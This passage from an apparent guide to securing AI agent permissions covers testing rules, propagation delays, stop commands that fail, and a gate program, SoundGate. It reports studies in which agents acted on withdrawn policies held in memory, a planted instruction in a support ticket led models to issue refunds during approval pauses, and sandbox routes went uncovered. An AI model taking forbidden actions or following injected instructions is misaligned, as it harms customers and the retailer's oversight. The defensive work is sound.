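- `/permissions` lists the permission rules and the file each one came from.

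Anthropic advises checking one machine before deploying a policy to the rest. This can reveal, for example, that an administrator has restricted access to the policy file so tightly that the developer's account can't read it. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook*, Claude Code then starts without the file, and only `/status` and `claude doctor` show that anything is wrong.

A status check confirms that the program has loaded a rule, but not that the rule works as intended. Testing the rule requires attempting a harmless action that it should block. *Permission Denied* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents in restricted environments, runs three kinds of probe before each agent starts. Direct probes attempt each forbidden operation. Adversarial probes test ways around the restriction, such as using a child process. Enablement probes check that permitted operations still work.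 If a required probe fails, the benchmark discards the environment and builds a new one.

For the Canadian limit, the engineer can use a test order worth $600 and a payment account that moves no money:

| Probe | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Refund of $501 through the gateway | Refused, and the log names the $500 rule |
| Refund of $499 through the gateway | Waits for a supervisor |
| Refund of $501 sent directly to the payment service | Refused |

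The engineer should send these calls without using the model, because a cautious model might decline to request a $501 refund and so hide a missing rule. The $499 call is needed because a broken refund tool would refuse both amounts, and its refusal of the $501 refund could be mistaken for the rule working.

A probe tests only the route it takes. In *The Compiler May Read It, the Agent May Not* (2026), a research team tried to keep part of its code away from a coding agent and examined 15 routes to the protected files. The sandbox alone covered seven, the permission rules alone covered one, both covered two, and neither covered five. Add-ons can open further routes. *Can Agents Trust Their Skills?* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined 11 open-source agents that load "skills", installable packages of instructions and code. One of them, OpenClaw, has a setting that lets programs bundled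 with an installed skill run without asking the user. The retailer should therefore repeat its probes after it installs anything new.

### Changes that arrive during a task

A new rule doesn't reach every running session at once. In Claude Code, the delay depends on how the organisation delivers its settings:

| Source | When a running session picks up a change |
|---|---|
| Administration console | At the next hourly check |
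| Device-management software | At the next check, every 30 minutes |
| Settings file on the machine | When the file changes |

Some settings take effect only when a session starts, and a new hook from the console doesn't take effect until the developer accepts it in a dialog. A required minimum version stops an outdated program from starting, but Anthropic notes that it doesn't end a session that is already running. If a stricter rule is urgent, the administrator should tell developers to close their sessions and start new ones.

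The refund agent's gateway applies the current policy to every call, so a session that started before the limit changed can't exceed the new one. But the model may still have the old limit in its conversation and promise a customer a $400 refund that the gateway will refuse. The retailer can prevent this by keeping the limit out of the prompt and having a tool supply it when needed.

Long-term memory makes the problem worse. *Revoked but Still Authoritative* (2026) tested agents whose memory contained withdrawn policies. Although the agents' prompts included a rule against each unsafe action, agents using the two memory systems exposed to the problem still took the action in 116 of 900 runs (12.9%). Most of these cases involved deleting backups, and without that scenario the rate was 4.6%. Agents made transfers above a limit in 7 of 180 runs. A filter that kept withdrawn policies out of the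 agents' memory searches reduced the total to zero. An operator who withdraws a permission should therefore remove or mark every stored copy of it, as well as changing the rule.

Actions already under way need separate decisions. Zhou and Zhang point out that a sub-agent can continue after the main agent's plan has changed, and that a queued message can outlast the approval behind it. Suppose the Canadian trial goes badly and the retailer restores the $200 limit while several $350 refunds are in progress:

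| State of the refund | What the retailer should do |
|---|---|
| Waiting for a supervisor | Withdraw the request and tell the customer |
| Approved but not yet sent | Check it against the restored policy, which refuses it |
| Sent, with no reply yet | Ask the payment service what happened before doing anything else |
| Paid | Record it as paid under the earlier policy |

### When a stop does not stop everything

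A stop command often fails to stop work in progress. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) reports a test in which someone interrupted an agent during a 30-second command. The program immediately reported that it had aborted the command, but in all three trials the command ran to the end and made its change.

*Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) tested six agent frameworks for such faults. The tests were small programs that used no language model and recorded exactly when each action took effect. Khan defined what would count as a failure before running them.

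| Fault | Frameworks affected |
|---|---|
| An action runs while a parallel action waits for approval | LangGraph (Python and JavaScript versions), LlamaIndex Workflows, Microsoft Agent Framework, OpenAI Agents SDK |
| An action from before the pause runs again after approval | Both versions of LangGraph |
| An action finishes after the program has reported the run as cancelled | All six, including CrewAI, in at least one configuration |
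| An action finishes after the program has reported a timeout | Both versions of LangGraph, Microsoft Agent Framework |

CrewAI avoids the first fault only because it has no approval step before a tool runs. In the other five, a pause holds one branch of the work while parallel branches continue. If the refund agent requests a $350 refund and, in the same turn, an email saying the money is on its way, the email goes out while the refund waits for the supervisor, and a refusal comes too late to stop the email.

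Khan then had four models work on three tasks that tend to trigger this fault in LangGraph. The test program put the approval pause on one branch and the consequential action on another. The action ran during the pause in 215 of 1,200 runs. This happened every time a model requested the calls together, but the program's layout made that result almost inevitable. How often models requested the calls together is therefore more informative. GPT-4o did this in 44% of its runs and DeepSeek's model in none. On a separate customer-service benchmark, GPT-4o and Claude mostly requested consequential actions one at a time, which suggests that the fault is uncommon in ordinary work.

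An attacker can make this happen more often. In another of Khan's tests, a support ticket contained a planted instruction to issue a refund. The models requested the refund alongside harmless lookups in 121 of 400 runs, and all 121 refunds went through during the pause.

Khan's repair, SoundGate, is a separate program that every action with an outside effect must consult first. It checks each request in this order:

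1. If someone has cancelled the run, refuse.
2. If the gate has already released this action in this run, refuse it as a duplicate.
3. If a person has already rejected the action, refuse.
4. If the action needs approval, hold it until someone decides.
5. Otherwise, release it.

With SoundGate in place, no action ran during a pause in either the 1,200 runs or the 400 runs with the planted instruction. The gate added about one millisecond to each action that changed something.

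SoundGate checks only what passes through it, so Khan also tested network restrictions that let a tool contact only the gate. With these restrictions, a tool that a developer forgot to connect to the gate fails with an error instead of acting. The operator must also give each action a suitable identifier. If the retailer identifies refunds only by order number, the gate will refuse a legitimate second refund when another item in the order breaks. Adding the complaint number to the identifier solves this.

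SoundGate can't recall an action it has already released. Similarly, *The Law of Stop* (2026) says that stopping a model leaves issued instructions running and completed changes in place. Fully stopping the refund agent therefore requires the gateway to cancel the run and refuse its later calls, the retailer to withdraw the agent's credential, and someone to check the payment service for refunds in progress.

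The person who pressed the button also needs an accurate account of the result. *Losing and Reclaiming Control* (2026), a study of public incidents with coding agents, found cases where a capped schedule kept running or an error message appeared for a change that had succeeded. It recommends separating completed actions from cancelled ones and showing what "Continue" will repeat before offering that option. The retailer's screen should add a third group for refunds whose outcome is still unknown.

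### Keeping the rules in order

Rules need upkeep even when the policy behind them stays the same. *The Compiler May Read It, the Agent May Not* describes five weeks of revisions to a deny list that protected the same two paths throughout. The list had blocked 15 commands from the protected folder but not from the protected file. The fourth revision closed that gap by adding 30 rules, none of which named a new command.

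Review time grows with the number of exceptions. If the retailer has 40 exceptions and spends 15 minutes reviewing each one every quarter, the reviews take 40 hours a year, or one hour per exception. An exception that saves staff less than an hour a year is therefore not worth keeping. If each exception has an expiry date, it is deleted unless someone justifies renewing it.

Each rule should also have an owner, recorded as a role instead of a person's name. When the only engineer who understood a rule leaves, colleagues tend to keep it because nobody knows what it prevents. Recording the reason with the original change helps, as does a test that fails if someone deletes the rule.

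Usage counts help the retailer find rules to remove. An allow rule that has matched nothing for six months is a good candidate for deletion, but a deny rule may have matched nothing only because the danger is rare. To test a deletion, the engineer can replay the log without the rule and then run the shorter policy in log-only mode.

Deleting a permission doesn't always remove the access it granted. *Aletheia* (2026), which tests whether coding agents have more permissions than they need, notes that a permission for a whole folder can preserve access to a file after someone deletes the file's own permission. After each deletion, the engineer should test whether the action is blocked by attempting it.

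Renaming a tool can disable a rule without anyone noticing. Suppose a developer renames `issue_refund` to `refund_order`. Under default deny, refunds stop, and customers soon complain. But if the policy allows every payment tool and has a separate rule that denies `issue_refund` calls above $500, that rule no longer applies, and the agent can refund any amount the payment service accepts. A check at each release should confirm that every tool named in the policy still exists and that every new tool has a rule of its own.

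The retailer can tie its reviews to events as well as dates:

| When | Review |
|---|---|
| Every release of a tool | Tool names, argument names and units |
| Every change of model | The full set of test cases, including false denials |
| Every week | Probes of the most important limits |
| Every quarter | Exceptions, owners, unused allow rules and expired dates |
| After any incident | The rule that should have stopped it, with a new test case |
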